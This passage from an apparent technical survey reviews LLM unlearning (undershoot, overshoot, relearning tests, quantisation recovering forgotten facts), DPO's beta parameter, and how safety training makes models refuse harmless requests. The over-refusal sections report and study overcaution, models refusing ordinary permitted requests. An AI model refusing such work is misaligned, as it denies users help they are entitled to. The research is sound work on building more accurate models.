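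The same combination can also give different results. In the table, gradient ascent with a drift penalty kept most of the retained knowledge, but in *Attention Smoothing Is All You Need For Unlearning* (2026), the same type of method brought it close to zero on the same news benchmark. Differences in run length or learning rate could explain this, since the loss has no end point and the result depends on how far the model has moved when training stops.

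The developer also has to set the weight on the retain term, $\lambda$. Zhang and colleagues varied it from 0 to 5 when using NPO to forget twenty TOFU authors. Utility rose throughout that range, but the match with the retrained reference improved up to a weight of 2 and was worse at 5. They suggest that a moderate retain term preserves the form of an answer while NPO removes the facts, so the model gives fluent but wrong replies, as a retrained model would, and that a heavier retain term weakens the forgetting. The best weight doesn't carry over to other forget sets. They needed a weight of 12 to forget 90% of the authors.

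### Settling short of the reference

When the push to forget fades and the retain term keeps pulling, the two can balance before the model reaches the reference. Yin, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Crossing the Margin Cliff*, measured where that happens. Their answer margin compares the right token $y_t$ with its strongest competitor:

$$m = \log p(y_t) - \log \max_{v \neq y_t} p(v).$$

It is positive when the right token is the model's first choice. Because even a model that has never seen an answer is sure of many easy words in it, they took the margin only at the position where each model is least certain. Subtracting the reference's average margin from the unlearned model's gives the gap,

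$$\Delta = m_{\text{unlearned}} - m_{\text{ref}}.$$

A positive gap means that the unlearned model still favours the right answers more than the reference does.

Yin and colleagues applied 14 unlearning methods to Llama-3 models of three sizes to make them forget twenty TOFU authors. In 41 of the 42 combinations, the margin after unlearning was still higher than the reference model's, a pattern they call the margin cliff. The 1-billion-parameter reference had an average margin of −4.01, so the strongest competitor was typically 55 times as probable as the right token. After unlearning, the margins lay between −2.33 and −0.14, so the competitor was between about 10 times and barely more than 1 times as probable. The one exception was GradDiff on the 8-billion-parameter model, where the margin ended 0.5 below the reference but the model's general abilities had collapsed.

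The pattern was much weaker on the MUSE news articles, where 11 of 13 methods finished within 1.1 of the reference, either above or below it. The evidence for a consistent shortfall therefore comes mainly from TOFU's short, uniform answers.

Their theorem explains the shortfall in two steps. A competitor can have at most the probability that the right token leaves over, so the margin is never lower than the token's log-odds:

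$$m \ge \log\frac{p}{1-p}.$$

The second step is an assumption: where training settles, the retain term holds the average log-odds $\ell$ of the forgotten tokens above some floor $\ell_\star$. It follows that

$$\Delta \ge \ell - m_{\text{ref}} \ge \ell_\star - m_{\text{ref}},$$

and if the floor is higher than the reference's margin, the unlearned model must stop short.

The inequality is simple, so the explanation depends on whether the floor exists. Yin and colleagues argue that the floor arises because the forget and retain sets share language. On TOFU, 44% of the distinct word pairs in the forget set also occur in the retain set. Making a forgotten token less likely therefore raises the loss on retained text, and the retain term opposes the change. With NPO and similar losses, the push to forget weakens as the token becomes less likely, so the retain term eventually balances it. This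 argument is plausible for those losses, but for GradDiff and three other methods the push doesn't weaken in this way, and Yin and colleagues assume the floor without deriving it.

They also checked the log-odds of the finished models and found them above the reference's margin in 34 of the 42 combinations. That guarantees a positive gap in those cases, though they had already measured the gap directly. The check shows that the bound is often tight enough to be useful, but not that the retain term keeps the log-odds up.

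If the account is right, extra epochs with the same loss don't change the model once the forgetting and retaining gradients cancel. To move that balance point, a developer has to change the loss or the weight on the retain term. However, a flat curve doesn't prove that training has reached the balance point, because NPO's weight on the forgetting gradient can become so small that slow progress looks like none.

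### Testing for undershoot by relearning

In a relearning test, the tester fine-tunes the unlearned model on a few of the forgotten examples and checks whether it can then produce the others. A model that was never trained on those other examples shouldn't be able to produce them.

Yin and colleagues retrained unlearned models on 20 of TOFU's 400 forgotten examples and report that this substantially restored the remaining answers for every unlearning method. One question asked for the name of an invented author born in Taipei. After unlearning with GradDiff, the 1-billion-parameter model replied "Chen Wei", followed by fragments of text. After retraining on examples that didn't include this question, it gave the original answer word for word, with the correct name, Hsiao Yun-Hwa.

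The average scores are harder to interpret. After relearning, the 14 methods averaged 0.41 on ROUGE-L, which measures overlap with the right answer from 0 to 1. In the TOFU tests by Pang and colleagues, models that had never seen the forgotten authors scored between 0.41 and 0.43, because a wrong answer can share most of its words with the right one. Those tests used other models and a smaller forget set, so the numbers aren't strictly comparable, but the 0.41 average could mean that the models regained fluency as much as that they regained facts. The verbatim answer and the 0.58 that one NPO variant reached are better evidence that facts returned.

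The margin helps predict which models relearn most. At the smallest model size, NPO and four of its variants ended with margins of about −2 and scored 0.34 to 0.37 after relearning. The six methods with margins above −1 scored 0.38 to 0.58. GradDiff is a slight exception, since it had the lowest margin of all but scored 0.43.

Unlearning that stopped short can also show up without any new training. *GROM* (Batorski, Spurek and Swoboda, 2026) cites evidence that quantisation, which stores each weight with fewer bits, brings back much of what a model seemed to have forgotten. The fine-tuning may have changed the weights so little that rounding them undoes the change.

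### A correction that goes too far

Yin and colleagues' remedy, Margin Calibration, gives training a target. For each token of a forgotten answer, it adds the loss

$$\frac{1}{\kappa}\log\left(1 + e^{\kappa(m - m_{\text{ref}})}\right),$$

where $m$ is the model's margin on that token and $m_{\text{ref}}$ the reference's. Its slope depends on the distance to the reference, so the push doesn't fade merely because the token has become improbable. With $\kappa = 5$, the slope is 0.99 when the margin is one unit too high, 0.5 when it equals the reference's and 0.007 when it is one unit too low. A second term penalises drift from the reference on unrelated instructions. The correction takes 80 steps of LoRA training on a model that has already undergone unlearning, and the original unlearning loss keeps running alongside it.

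The correction brought the margin below the reference's in 66 of 70 combinations of method, model size and forget set. It also lowered the score after relearning in all 97 comparisons across models and benchmarks. For the 14 methods on the smallest model, the average score fell from 0.41 to 0.18.

This also removed much of what the model was supposed to keep. TOFU utility on the same models fell from 0.27 to 0.11 when a single evaluation program scored both versions. (The headline figures, 0.44 and 0.11, exaggerate the loss because they come from two different programs.) On MMLU, a general-knowledge test where guessing scores 0.25, three of the 14 corrected models dropped from about 0.47 to between 0.26 and 0.29. Larger models mostly kept their scores, with 11 of 14 losing no more than 0.03. One method, JensUn, reversed the trend. It lost little at the smallest size, but at 8 billion parameters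 its MMLU score fell from 0.67 to 0.24 after the correction.

Most corrected models also went far past the target. The average gap was −30.8 for the smallest model and −69.1 for the largest. A gap of −30.8 means that the right token was about 20 trillion times less likely, relative to its strongest competitor, than in the reference. Once the margin is below the reference, the added loss almost stops pushing it down but doesn't pull it back up, and the original loss is still active. The original loss's push doesn't fade in GradDiff and two related methods, which ended 82 to 96 below the reference on the smallest model, while NPO and its seven variants ended only 1 to 15 below. A push that doesn't fade can't be the whole explanation, because JensUn's does fade and it still ended 73 below.

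This overshoot is about as visible to an outsider as the earlier undershoot. Yin and colleagues measured how well the model's loss on a text reveals whether the text was in the training data, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect detection. The average score fell from 0.85 before the correction to 0.17 after it. An outsider can turn a score of 0.17 into 0.83 by reversing the detector's predictions.

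In most cases, the correction replaces undershoot with overshoot. This can still be useful to a developer who mainly fears relearning, but it fails the standard of matching a retrained model. Two NPO variants, RSNPO and CRNPO, came nearest the target, ending only 1.0 and 0.9 below the reference on the smallest model. They were also the only two of the 14 whose answers passed the statistical test for a match with the reference, so ending close to its margin seems to have some value. But their utility had fallen to 0.07 and 0.04, so matching the reference on the forget set had not preserved performance elsewhere.

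Ending the correction sooner didn't reliably help either. Yin and colleagues tried stopping it when the gap reached −2, −5 or −10, and after 20 or 40 steps. After GradDiff, utility was zero in all five cases, compared with 0.11 after the full 80 steps. Quadrupling the weight of the drift penalty doubled utility to 0.22 and lowered the score after relearning from 0.16 to 0.05. They conclude that the damage came from pressure on the wrong tokens, not from too many steps. After NPO, stopping at a gap of −5 raised utility only from 0.21 to 0.24, and the model relearned slightly more.

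### What the loss means for stopping

Gradient ascent needs an external stopping rule, and so does GradDiff unless its retain term happens to keep it from going too far. The checks have to be frequent. In the smallest TOFU task, checking every ten steps would have missed the peak at step six.

NPO with a retain term usually allows more time, but a stopping rule can only choose among the models that training produces. A rule that stopped training once the margin reached the reference margin would never have triggered in 41 of the 42 combinations. The developer would have to change $\beta$, the retain weight or the loss, and then watch for overshoot again. With Margin Calibration, the target needs a lower limit as well as an upper one, and the rule must include a separate test of retained abilities.

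Developers who unlearn without gradual training still have to choose how much to change the model. Batorski and colleagues, for example, calculate a single change to selected weight matrices that lowers the logits of the forgotten tokens by an amount the developer chooses, while disturbing the retained text as little as possible.

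## Overshoot in refusal and preference training, and whether it can be undone

In refusal training, the gradient shrinks as refusals become likely, so the training can't diverge as gradient ascent does. It overshoots instead by teaching the model to refuse harmless requests as well as the harmful ones in the training data. Preference training is limited in a similar way, but it may still make the model lose abilities that the preference data were not meant to change.

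### How refusals spread to harmless requests

Most of the words in a harmful request are harmless. A request for a fake testimonial video may include "can you help me" and "create a video", and training links refusal to the whole request, including these phrases. Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026) call such harmless phrases refusal triggers in *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*.

In one experiment, GPT-4o removed the harmful intent from each harmful training request and kept the rest. For example, a request for ways to break into a filing cabinet and steal documents became one about opening the cabinet legally. An "uncensored" version of Llama 3, which rarely refuses anything, refused 3.6% of these cleaned-up requests. After training on refusals alone, it refused all of them. When harmless examples carried 80% of the weight in the loss, it refused 71%. GPT-4o also reworded the requests in stages.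 The same model refused less often as they became less like the training data, but it still refused 45% of the most distant versions, which had lost several of their details.

Resemblance can't be the whole explanation. In another run, Xue and colleagues mixed the refusals with about 22,000 general instructions and ordinary answers, and the model then refused 96% of grade-school maths problems. They suggest that technical words such as "inject" and "drop" trigger refusals of database questions, but school maths contains few such words. The model seems to have learned to refuse almost anything, which is surprising given how many examples of answering it was trained on.

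Even correct answers to dangerous-looking harmless requests don't always prevent over-refusal. Chen, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Over-refusal in Safety-aligned Large Language Models*, looked for the reason in the gradients. For a harmless request $x$, let

$$m = \log P(\text{refusal} \mid x) - \log P(\text{answer} \mid x),$$

so that a higher $m$ means a stronger preference for refusing. A small training step on harmful examples, with average gradient $\bar g$ and learning rate $\eta$, changes it by about

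$$\eta\,\langle g_{\text{refusal}} - g_{\text{answer}},\; \bar g\rangle.$$

Here $g_{\text{refusal}}$ is the gradient the harmless request would produce if its label were a refusal, and $g_{\text{answer}}$ is the gradient it produces with its proper answer. The preference for refusing rises whenever the harmful examples' gradient aligns better with $g_{\text{refusal}}$ than with $g_{\text{answer}}$. A developer could track $m$ during training as an early warning.

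Chen and colleagues found this alignment in Llama-2-7B-Chat. The gradients of harmful examples also resembled one another and lay mostly in the span of a few directions, which they call the refusal subspace. The effects of these gradients therefore add up over many steps, while the gradients of harmless examples point in more varied directions and partly cancel.

Some of the gradient alignment probably comes from the replies. Refusals are repetitive, so two requests paired with refusals will produce similar gradients even if they have little else in common. But the dangerous-looking requests had gradients closer to those of the harmful requests even when paired with their proper answers, so shared features of the requests seem to matter too.

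### How quickly over-refusal grows

López-Ávila and colleagues provide the longest refusal-training run with saved checkpoints. To make the training data for their political refusals, they instructed Qwen3-8B to refuse each harmful prompt, retried with stronger instructions when it complied, and kept the refusals that an automated judge accepted. They then trained the model on 40,401 of these prompt-refusal pairs, leaving out the instruction to refuse, and saved a checkpoint after each of 12 epochs.

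| Epoch | Refusal of harmful political prompts | Refusal of safe prompts in XSTest | Unsafe answers on three other tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.47% | 2.0% | 26.26% |
| 4 | 84.75% | 74.0% | 0.14% |
| 12 (mean of two seeds) | 83.6% | 70.0% | 0.2% |

Training on political prompts alone also made the model safer on other subjects. The slight decline in over-refusal by epoch 12 means little, because two seeds of the same recipe differed by up to 8 percentage points on this measure.

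These figures can't show whether over-refusal jumped or grew steadily. López-Ávila and colleagues give numbers for epochs 0, 4 and 12 and plot the other epochs as curves. The rise ended within the first third of the run, which contains about 20,000 training steps. Even a curve with a point for every epoch has about 5,050 steps between points.

Another of their measurements suggests that much of the change came early. In five runs trained only on refusals, the rate of unsafe answers varied by an average of 0.55 percentage points across the evaluated epochs. The rate was 26% before training, so nearly all of the fall must have happened before the first of those checkpoints. Over-refusal may also have changed mostly before then.

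Overshoot can become severe after far fewer examples than the political run used. Gupta, Shah and Zhang (2026), in *Self-Mined Hardness for Safety Fine-Tuning*, started with 5,000 jailbreaks, which are harmful requests disguised as role-play, hypotheticals or similar. They had Llama-3-8B-Instruct answer each one 64 times and kept the prompts that sometimes, but not always, drew a harmful answer. They then trained the model on the hardest half of these, 1,194 prompts, each paired with a safe answer the model had already written. That is about 3% as many examples as in one epoch of the political run. Refusal of harmless prompts that look like jailbreaks rose from 22% to 84% on one test and from 20% to 80% on another.

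To check that the harmful prompts were the cause, Gupta and colleagues trained another copy on the same number of ordinary harmless prompts, and its refusal of the look-alikes rose by only 8 to 10 percentage points. After the jailbreak training, the smaller Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct refused even more of the look-alikes, at 90% and 94%. The paper reports only one checkpoint per run, so its results show how few examples are enough but not how suddenly refusals increased.

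The best evidence for a gradual effect comes from varying the amount of safety data. In *Preventing Catastrophic Forgetting*, Pham, Thalanki and colleagues (2025) added between 50 and 1,000 randomly chosen safety examples to 20,000 ordinary instructions and trained a separate Llama-2-7B model on each mixture.

| Safety examples added | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| 50 | 50.7% |
| 100 | 38.7% |
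| 150 | 27.4% |
| 250 | 14.4% |
| 350 | 10.5% |
| 500 | 8.7% |
| 1,000 | 7.1% |

Results for neighbouring amounts of safety data differ by no more than about 13 percentage points, and most of the benefit arrives by 250 examples. Pham and colleagues also report that too many safety examples made the models reject harmless queries, so the last few hundred add little safety and some risk of overshoot. Each row describes a finished model, so although the results vary smoothly with the amount of data, behaviour could still change abruptly between steps of a single training run.

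The number of examples alone doesn't reliably predict the effect of training either. At 150 examples, choosing clear refusals spread evenly over types of harm lowered the attack success rate from 27.4% to 20.4%. In *DataRx*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found that randomly chosen safety data helped some combinations of model and task, did little for others and occasionally made things worse. Examples the model had previously answered unsafely helped more than those it already refused, even when all used the same refusal text.

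### Harmless examples move the trade-off

A developer who sees over-refusal grow can stop earlier, but can also change the data. Gupta and colleagues tested this cleanly by alternating the same harmful prompts, in the same order, with an equal number of harmless look-alikes. These are their results for the 8-billion-parameter model:

| Training data | Successful jailbreaks | Refusal of look-alikes | Refusal of ordinary harmless prompts |
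|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 11.5% | 22.4% | 4.5% |
| Hardest harmful prompts | 2.1% | 83.8% | 32.0% |
| Hardest harmful prompts and look-alikes | 5.1% | 49.0% | 14.3% |
| Random harmful prompts | 3.1% | 78.6% | 35.7% |
| Random harmful prompts and look-alikes | 7.9% | 30.0% | 16.7% |

The look-alikes reduced over-refusal far more than they weakened the defence, but the model still refused more harmless prompts than it had before training. Replacing the hardest harmful prompts with random ones further reduced refusal of look-alikes but also let more jailbreaks through. The same number of harmful examples can therefore cause quite different amounts of overshoot.

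The harmless examples work best when they resemble the harmful ones. Xue and colleagues replaced their 22,000 general instructions with 248 cleaned-up versions of the harmful training requests. Refusal of everyday requests fell from 57% to 21%, and refusal of maths problems from 96% to 1%, but the share of harmful requests that got through on one test rose from 1.4% to 8.0%. When they used reworded versions with one detail missing, the model refused 55% of everyday requests, so even a small loss of resemblance undid most of the benefit.

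López-Ávila and colleagues built pairs of prompts that resemble each other in this way. In one pair, the harmless prompt asks what part the Australian Border Force played in a refugee policy, and the harmful one asks for an argument condemning its enforcement. Adding about 5,000 of the harmless prompts to one dataset reduced wrongful refusals on new pairs from 32.9% to 4.2%. Refusal of the harmful prompts fell only from 91.9% to 87.7%.

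The improvement was limited to the area the training data covered. In another comparison, paired data lowered wrongful refusals on the political pairs from 53.0% to 4.6% but left over-refusal on XSTest at 13.2%. A different set of about 12,000 harmless prompts that look dangerous, such as ones using "shoot" in the context of a competitive game, did reduce refusals on XSTest. A developer therefore needs harmless examples from each area where users are likely to be wrongly refused.

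Harmless data also changes the effect of further training. When general harmless answers were mixed into one of the political datasets, over-refusal fell from 25.2% at epoch 4 to 13.2% at epoch 12. But by epoch 12 the model gave unsafe answers to 18.5% of harmful requests on other subjects, not far below the original 26.3%. In a run whose harmless answers came from Qwen3-8B itself, over-refusal at epoch 12 was only 3.0%, but 20.6% of answers to harmful requests on other subjects were unsafe. Both models still refused more than three-quarters of the harmful political prompts.

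That may be what a developer wants if the policy concerns only politics. A developer who also wants the broader protection would have to stop training earlier or add refusals on other subjects. When some of the data encourage refusal and some discourage it, training for longer doesn't necessarily make the model refuse more.

Chen and colleagues combined suitable data with a change to the updates. Their 500 training examples included 100 dangerous-looking harmless requests with proper answers. From the gradient $g$ of each such request, they removed the part that lay in the refusal subspace:

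$$\tilde g = g - V_k V_k^\top g.$$

The columns of $V_k$ are the $k$ main directions of the harmful gradients, with $k = 10$. A second loss pushed apart the model's internal representations of harmful requests and dangerous-looking ones.

With the method, Llama-2-7B-Chat went from answering 26% of the hard harmless requests in OR-Bench to answering 77%, while its safety score on JailbreakBench stayed at 0.96. Ordinary fine-tuning on the same kinds of data reached 66%, so the data accounts for about four-fifths of the gain. The result doesn't fully confirm the proposed mechanism, because the method changes only the updates from harmless requests. The gradients from harmful requests are unchanged and still affect how the model responds to harmless ones.

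Refusal rates from these studies aren't comparable because the studies measure refusal differently. Xue and colleagues searched answers for phrases such as "Sorry, I cannot" and found that Llama-2-7B-Chat initially refused 5% of OR-Bench's hard harmless requests. Chen and colleagues had GPT-5.1 judge compliance and found that the same model failed to comply with 74% of the requests in their portion of the test. Depending on the measure, a developer would see either hardly any over-refusal to fix or a severe case.

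### Direct preference optimisation and its parameter β

For a preferred answer $y_w$ and a rejected answer $y_l$ to the same prompt $x$, the margin in DPO compares the trained model $P$ with the original $P_0$:

$$\Delta = \log\frac{P(y_w \mid x)}{P(y_l \mid x)} - \log\frac{P_0(y_w \mid x)}{P_0(y_l \mid x)}.$$

It starts at zero and grows as the model's preference for $y_w$ becomes stronger than it was originally. The loss is

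$$L_{\text{DPO}} = -\log\sigma(\beta\Delta),$$

where $\sigma$ is the same function as in NPO. The push to increase the margin has the size $\beta\,\sigma(-\beta\Delta)$, which fades as the margin grows.

A rising margin between the preferred and rejected answers is a poor reason on its own to keep training. The loss depends only on this difference in log-probability, so it can improve while both answers become less likely. If the log-probability of the preferred answer falls from −20 to −25 and that of the rejected one from −22 to −40, the margin grows from 2 to 15, but the preferred answer becomes about 150 times less likely. *Unintentional Unalignment* calls this likelihood displacement and shows that the lost probability can even move to answers with the opposite meaning.

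Developers usually regard β as a restraint on how far the model may drift from the original. The sigmoid factor falls to 1% at a margin of about 46 when $\beta = 0.1$, and at a margin of about 460 when $\beta = 0.01$. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes 0.01 as very aggressive, 0.1 as the standard choice and 0.5 as very conservative.

In a run of limited length, a smaller β doesn't always produce more drift. Kruzhilov (2026), in *Disentangling Optimization Scale from Preference Scale in DPO*, points out that β also multiplies the gradient, so a very small value makes each update tiny. Suppose learning effectively ends when the push falls below some level $\tau$. For $\beta > 2\tau$, the margin it reaches is

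$$\Delta^* = \frac{1}{\beta}\log\left(\frac{\beta}{\tau}-1\right).$$

With $\tau = 0.0006$, close to the value Kruzhilov estimated for one set-up, this gives margins of about 420 at $\beta = 0.002$, 275 at 0.01 and 51 at 0.1. At $\beta = 0.001$ the push is too weak from the start, so the margin stays at zero. The margin is largest when $\beta$ is about $4.6\tau$.

Training runs on Qwen3-4B-Instruct with plain gradient descent showed the same general pattern. KL divergence from the original model averaged 0.83 per token at $\beta = 0.002$ and 0.54 at $\beta = 0.01$, while the smallest values of $\beta$ barely changed the model. The effect is much less visible with AdamW, except at very small $\beta$.

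### A sweep of β in three models

*The Viscosity of Logic* (Pollanen, 2026) tested how β, a setting of the loss, affects abilities that preference training isn't supposed to change. The study trained Mistral-7B, LLaMA-2-7B and Qwen-1.5-7B at 13 values of β from 0.0005 to 0.1. Each run started from the original model and lasted 200 steps with four preference pairs per step, using AdamW and LoRA. Because the study varied β rather than the length of training, a sharp change between two values of β doesn't imply a sharp change between two training steps.

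After each run, 14 short probes tested logic, arithmetic, formatting, resistance to false claims and the handling of negation. A probe's score is the difference in average log-probability per token between a correct and an incorrect answer, and a positive score means that the model favours the correct one. These are some of the results for Mistral:

| β | Logic | Formatting | Preference margin |
|---|---|---|---|
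| 0.0005 | −0.40 | +4.44 | 1.4 |
| 0.001 | −0.65 | −0.62 | 3.1 |
| 0.006 | −0.23 | −1.11 | 6.7 |
| 0.008 | +0.16 | −1.11 | 7.3 |
| 0.009 | −0.06 | −1.00 | 5.0 |
| 0.010 | +0.04 | −0.90 | 5.3 |
| 0.012 | +0.15 | −1.09 | 4.5 |
| 0.015 | −0.04 | −1.14 | 4.5 |
| 0.100 | −0.38 | −1.24 | 8.3 |

The logic score is positive only at $\beta$ values of 0.008, 0.010 and 0.012, which Pollanen interprets as a narrow band in which the model's reasoning reorganises. Qwen's scores changed smoothly over the same range. LLaMA's logic score was −0.95 at $\beta = 0.01$, and in an extra test with learning rates 20-fold apart, it stayed negative at all three values of $\beta$.

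The band in Mistral is weak evidence for a sharp transition. Across five seeds at $\beta = 0.006$, the logic score had a variance of 0.016, or a standard deviation of about 0.13, so the positive scores in the table are hardly larger than the variation between seeds. Pollanen acknowledges that the sign can flip from seed to seed. In the same measurement, Mistral's variance was 27 times LLaMA's for logic and more than 2,000 times LLaMA's for resistance to false claims. The second ratio looks dramatic because LLaMA's variance on false claims was only 0.0003, but Mistral's standard deviation on them, almost 0.9, is large in its own right.

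The logic score also averages just three probes. One was correct at every value of β, another was never correct, and the third was correct only at 0.001, outside the band. No probe changed from wrong to right inside the band, so the average crossed zero because the sizes of the scores shifted. At 0.001 the model favoured the correct answer on two of the three probes, more than at any other value, yet its average was the lowest of all 13 in the sweep.

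The formatting score changed much more, dropping from +4.44 to −0.62 between the two smallest values of β. This result comes from four probes and a single run, so it also needs repeating, but it is a better candidate for a sharp loss than any change in the logic scores.

Pollanen also measured roughness, the average change in the preference margin from one step to the next:

$$R = \frac{1}{T-1}\sum_{t=2}^{T}|m_t-m_{t-1}|.$$

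Here $m_t$ is the preference margin at step $t$ and $T$ is the number of steps. Roughness peaked at $\beta = 0.008$ and was 37% lower at 0.009, near one edge of the band. Roughness might help a developer decide where to test more values of β, but it can't be evidence of a change in reasoning if the band itself is doubtful.

Across the 13 LLaMA runs, those with higher preference margins tended to have lower logic scores ($r = -0.91$), so choosing the run with the highest margin would tend to select one with a low logic score. In Mistral, the margin's correlation with logic was +0.27, but its correlations with formatting and negation were −0.70 and −0.64.

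A correlation measures how closely two quantities move together, not how large the loss is. Pollanen reports that LLaMA's logic scores barely responded to training, so a near-perfect correlation could still describe a small decline. The preference margin may also be hard to compare across runs. The paper doesn't specify whether the margin includes the factor β, and if it does, part of the margin's rise reflects the larger β. All the runs had the same length, so the result is relevant to choosing β rather than to deciding when to stop a run.

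Broader tests might give different results. Mistral's accuracy on GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems, was highest at $\beta = 0.02$. Pollanen takes this as a sign that a model can do well on a benchmark even when its reasoning is damaged, and describes the logic scores at that value as strongly negative. But the logic score there was −0.02, about as close to zero as any in the sweep.

Pollanen treats a larger β as more alignment pressure, the reverse of the usual interpretation. Kruzhilov's results suggest that neither interpretation is reliable without measuring how far each model has drifted. The sweep does show that a small change in β or in the seed can noticeably alter side effects in one model and hardly matter in another.

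### Whether lowering the pressure repairs the damage

Hysteresis means the final state depends on the path, so lowering the dose doesn't restore the earlier state. Pollanen tested for it by training Mistral along two paths with five seeds each. Path A used $\beta = 0.01$ for 200 steps. Path B used 0.02 for 200 steps, then 0.01 for another 200.

| Ability | Path A | Path B | p-value, paired t-test |
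|---|---|---|---|
| Logic | +0.29 | −0.12 | 0.032 |
| Formatting | −0.76 | −1.02 | 0.021 |
| Resistance to false claims | −0.75 | −1.71 | 0.109 |

Path B scored lower on all three. For logic, the Wilcoxon signed-rank test gave a p-value of 0.0625. This is the lowest two-sided value the test can produce with five pairs, so the result doesn't contradict the t-test. But a standard correction for three comparisons would require a p-value below about 0.017, and none of the results meets that threshold.

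The larger problem is that Path B also had twice as much training. Pollanen presents the extra steps as making its lower scores more surprising, but the longer training may well have caused the damage. The study has no run of 400 steps at $\beta = 0.01$, which would separate the two explanations. It therefore shows that 200 further steps at the lower value failed to bring the scores up to those of Path A, but not that the time at 0.02 caused the loss.

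The probe results add further doubt. Path A repeats a setting from the main sweep, but the logic score was +0.04 in the sweep and +0.29 in Path A. Resistance to false claims was +1.25 in the sweep and averaged −0.75 over the five seeds of Path A. That difference of 2.0 between runs with the same settings is twice the gap between the two paths.

*Capability Traps in DPO*, presented at the ICML conference in 2026, is probably a later version of this work. Its summary describes the same kind of experiment on three open models, including the fall in one model's logic as the preference score rose and the test of aggressive training followed by gentler training. However, it reports lasting damage to maths and formatting, and doesn't mention lasting damage to logic. Formatting is the only ability for which both accounts report a lasting loss, and the case for hysteresis in logic looks weaker than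 the first paper suggested.

### Returning to a checkpoint or training the damage away

Loading a saved checkpoint reverses any damage that came after it, including damage with hysteresis, because it restores the earlier weights exactly. With LoRA, the developer can also recover the original model by switching off the added matrices. López-Ávila and colleagues did this during training to get the original model's probabilities for their drift penalty. Going back discards everything the model learned after that point, including the wanted refusals. If training then resumes with the same data and settings, the damage will probably return.

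A developer can also keep the later weights and try to repair the damage with further training. Success depends on whether the forgetting is reversible, meaning that a little more training restores the ability without teaching it from scratch. Developers hope for reversibility when the model has lost something it should have kept, but in unlearning, reversible forgetting of the target is a failure, which relearning tests are meant to expose.

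Over-refusal often seems to be reversible. Chen and colleagues started with Llama-2-7B-Chat, which had already been through safety training and refused too much. Ordinary fine-tuning on 500 examples for five epochs raised its compliance on XSTest from 80% to 90% and on the OR-Bench requests from 26% to 66%. Its score on JailbreakBench didn't change, and its score on another collection of safety tests fell only from 0.998 to 0.979. The model also complied more on two tests that supplied no training examples. It had evidently kept the ability to answer these requests.

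There is less evidence about lost reasoning or formatting skills. Pollanen continued with the same preference objective at a different β and didn't train on examples of the damaged skills. The skills may have been gone, or the continued training may not have encouraged their use. A relearning test on formatting problems could distinguish these cases if the original model went through the same training for comparison. Quick recovery would mean the skill was still largely intact.

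Repair can also undo the intervention. In the political run that cut over-refusal from 25.2% to 13.2%, the model lost much of its protection on other subjects. A developer therefore has to repeat the harmful-request tests after every repair. It is also worth keeping one checkpoint from just before the repair and one from before any change of β, because later training may not recover either.

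## How much removal is enough

A developer with a full set of checkpoints still has to decide how far the target metric should move. Unlearning has three obvious targets. The model could stop producing the forgotten content, it could match a retrained reference model, or it could be no more accurate about the forgotten facts than about similar facts it never learned. These targets can be far apart, so a stopping rule that uses the wrong one will remove too much or too little, even if it stops exactly at that target.

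### Why zero can be too far

As in MUSE, retrained references usually score well above zero on the forget set. In *Cascade* (2026), the retrained Llama and Qwen references had probability scores of 0.12 and 0.11 for the right answers, and the answers they generated had ROUGE overlaps of 0.39 and 0.41 with the right ones. Yet *Cascade* treats lower scores as better all the way to zero, and counts it as a success that its own method nearly eliminates the overlap on the Llama model. Judged against the retrained reference, that is too much removal, because a model can reach zero overlap only by avoiding even ordinary wrong answers.

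Removing too much can also damage what the model should keep. *Confess What You Know* (2026) ran gradient ascent on a mixture of examples that the model had memorised and examples it had never seen. The never-seen examples added little forgetting but caused most of the damage to the retain set. The paper suggests this is because the gradient on a never-seen example has no memorised content to act on, so it overlaps broadly with the gradient on retained text. A fact the model has already forgotten is much like one it has never seen, so continuing to remove it probably does more damage and brings less benefit, although the experiment didn't test this directly.

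The score can also reach zero before enough has been removed. In *Can a Language Model Learn Facts Continually in Its Weights?* (2026), models learned a series of facts one after another, and could no longer answer any test question correctly about some of the earlier ones. When training had repeated the same statements, those facts kept about 69% of the log-probability they had gained when the model first learned them. Most of the wrong answers gave the newest fact. A count of correct answers can therefore be zero whether a model has lost too little or too much.

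### An experiment with a known answer

Comparing possible targets requires cases where the right level is known. Yang and Yeung (2026), in *Unlearning as Distribution Restoration*, created such cases with invented facts. They trained a base model further on Wikipedia text mixed with four facts to be forgotten later and four to be kept, each in three phrasings. They trained another copy on the same stream, minus the four facts to be forgotten, as the retrained reference. Nine models with 360 million to 1.7 billion parameters, each trained with five seeds, gave 45 combinations, each with its own reference.

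The task is realistic because the model also has to keep some facts. Otherwise, going back to the base model would have been a perfect solution. Going back leaves an NLL of 6.6 on the kept facts, compared with 2.4 for the reference.

Yang and Yeung made 820 unlearned candidates from the 45 trained models, 16 or 20 per combination. They made some with gradient ascent or NPO with a retain term, and others with KL reversion, which trains the model to match the base model on the forgotten facts and its own earlier behaviour on the rest. Two further methods edit the weights more directly. One subtracts the weight change that learning only the forgotten facts would cause, and the other learns which weights to switch off.

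Their distances are in nats, the unit of an NLL computed with natural logarithms. A difference of one nat means one probability is about 2.7 times the other, and two nats mean a factor of about 7.4.

### Asking in other words

A common way to judge an unlearned model is to measure how closely its probabilities match the reference's on the phrasings used in training. Yang and Yeung tested the candidates that did well on this measure with phrasings that no training had used. On these, the NLL of the forgotten facts was on average 2.82 nats below the never-learned level (confidence interval 2.48 to 3.16), which means the models gave the supposedly forgotten answers about 17 times the probability they should have had.

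These models scored well because the measure tested only the sentences that training had changed. Gradient ascent, NPO and KL reversion all use a loss on particular sentences, and they mostly suppressed the facts in those sentences while leaving them accessible through other wordings. KL reversion also trains the model to behave like the base model on those sentences, and since neither the base model nor the reference has seen the facts, this is close to training on the measure itself. A check on the new phrasings found leftover knowledge in 77 to 87% of the candidates from these three methods. The methods that edit weights more directly removed the facts across phrasings but damaged the facts the model was meant to keep.

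This finding also weakens one of Yang and Yeung's conclusions. They argue that good unlearning restores the earlier model, as KL reversion tries to do, rather than merely suppressing answers, as gradient ascent and NPO do. Their main evidence is that the restoring methods ended about twice as close to the reference, but they measured that distance on the training phrasings. In their later, stricter test on new phrasings, no KL reversion candidates passed, while about 4% of the gradient ascent and NPO candidates did.

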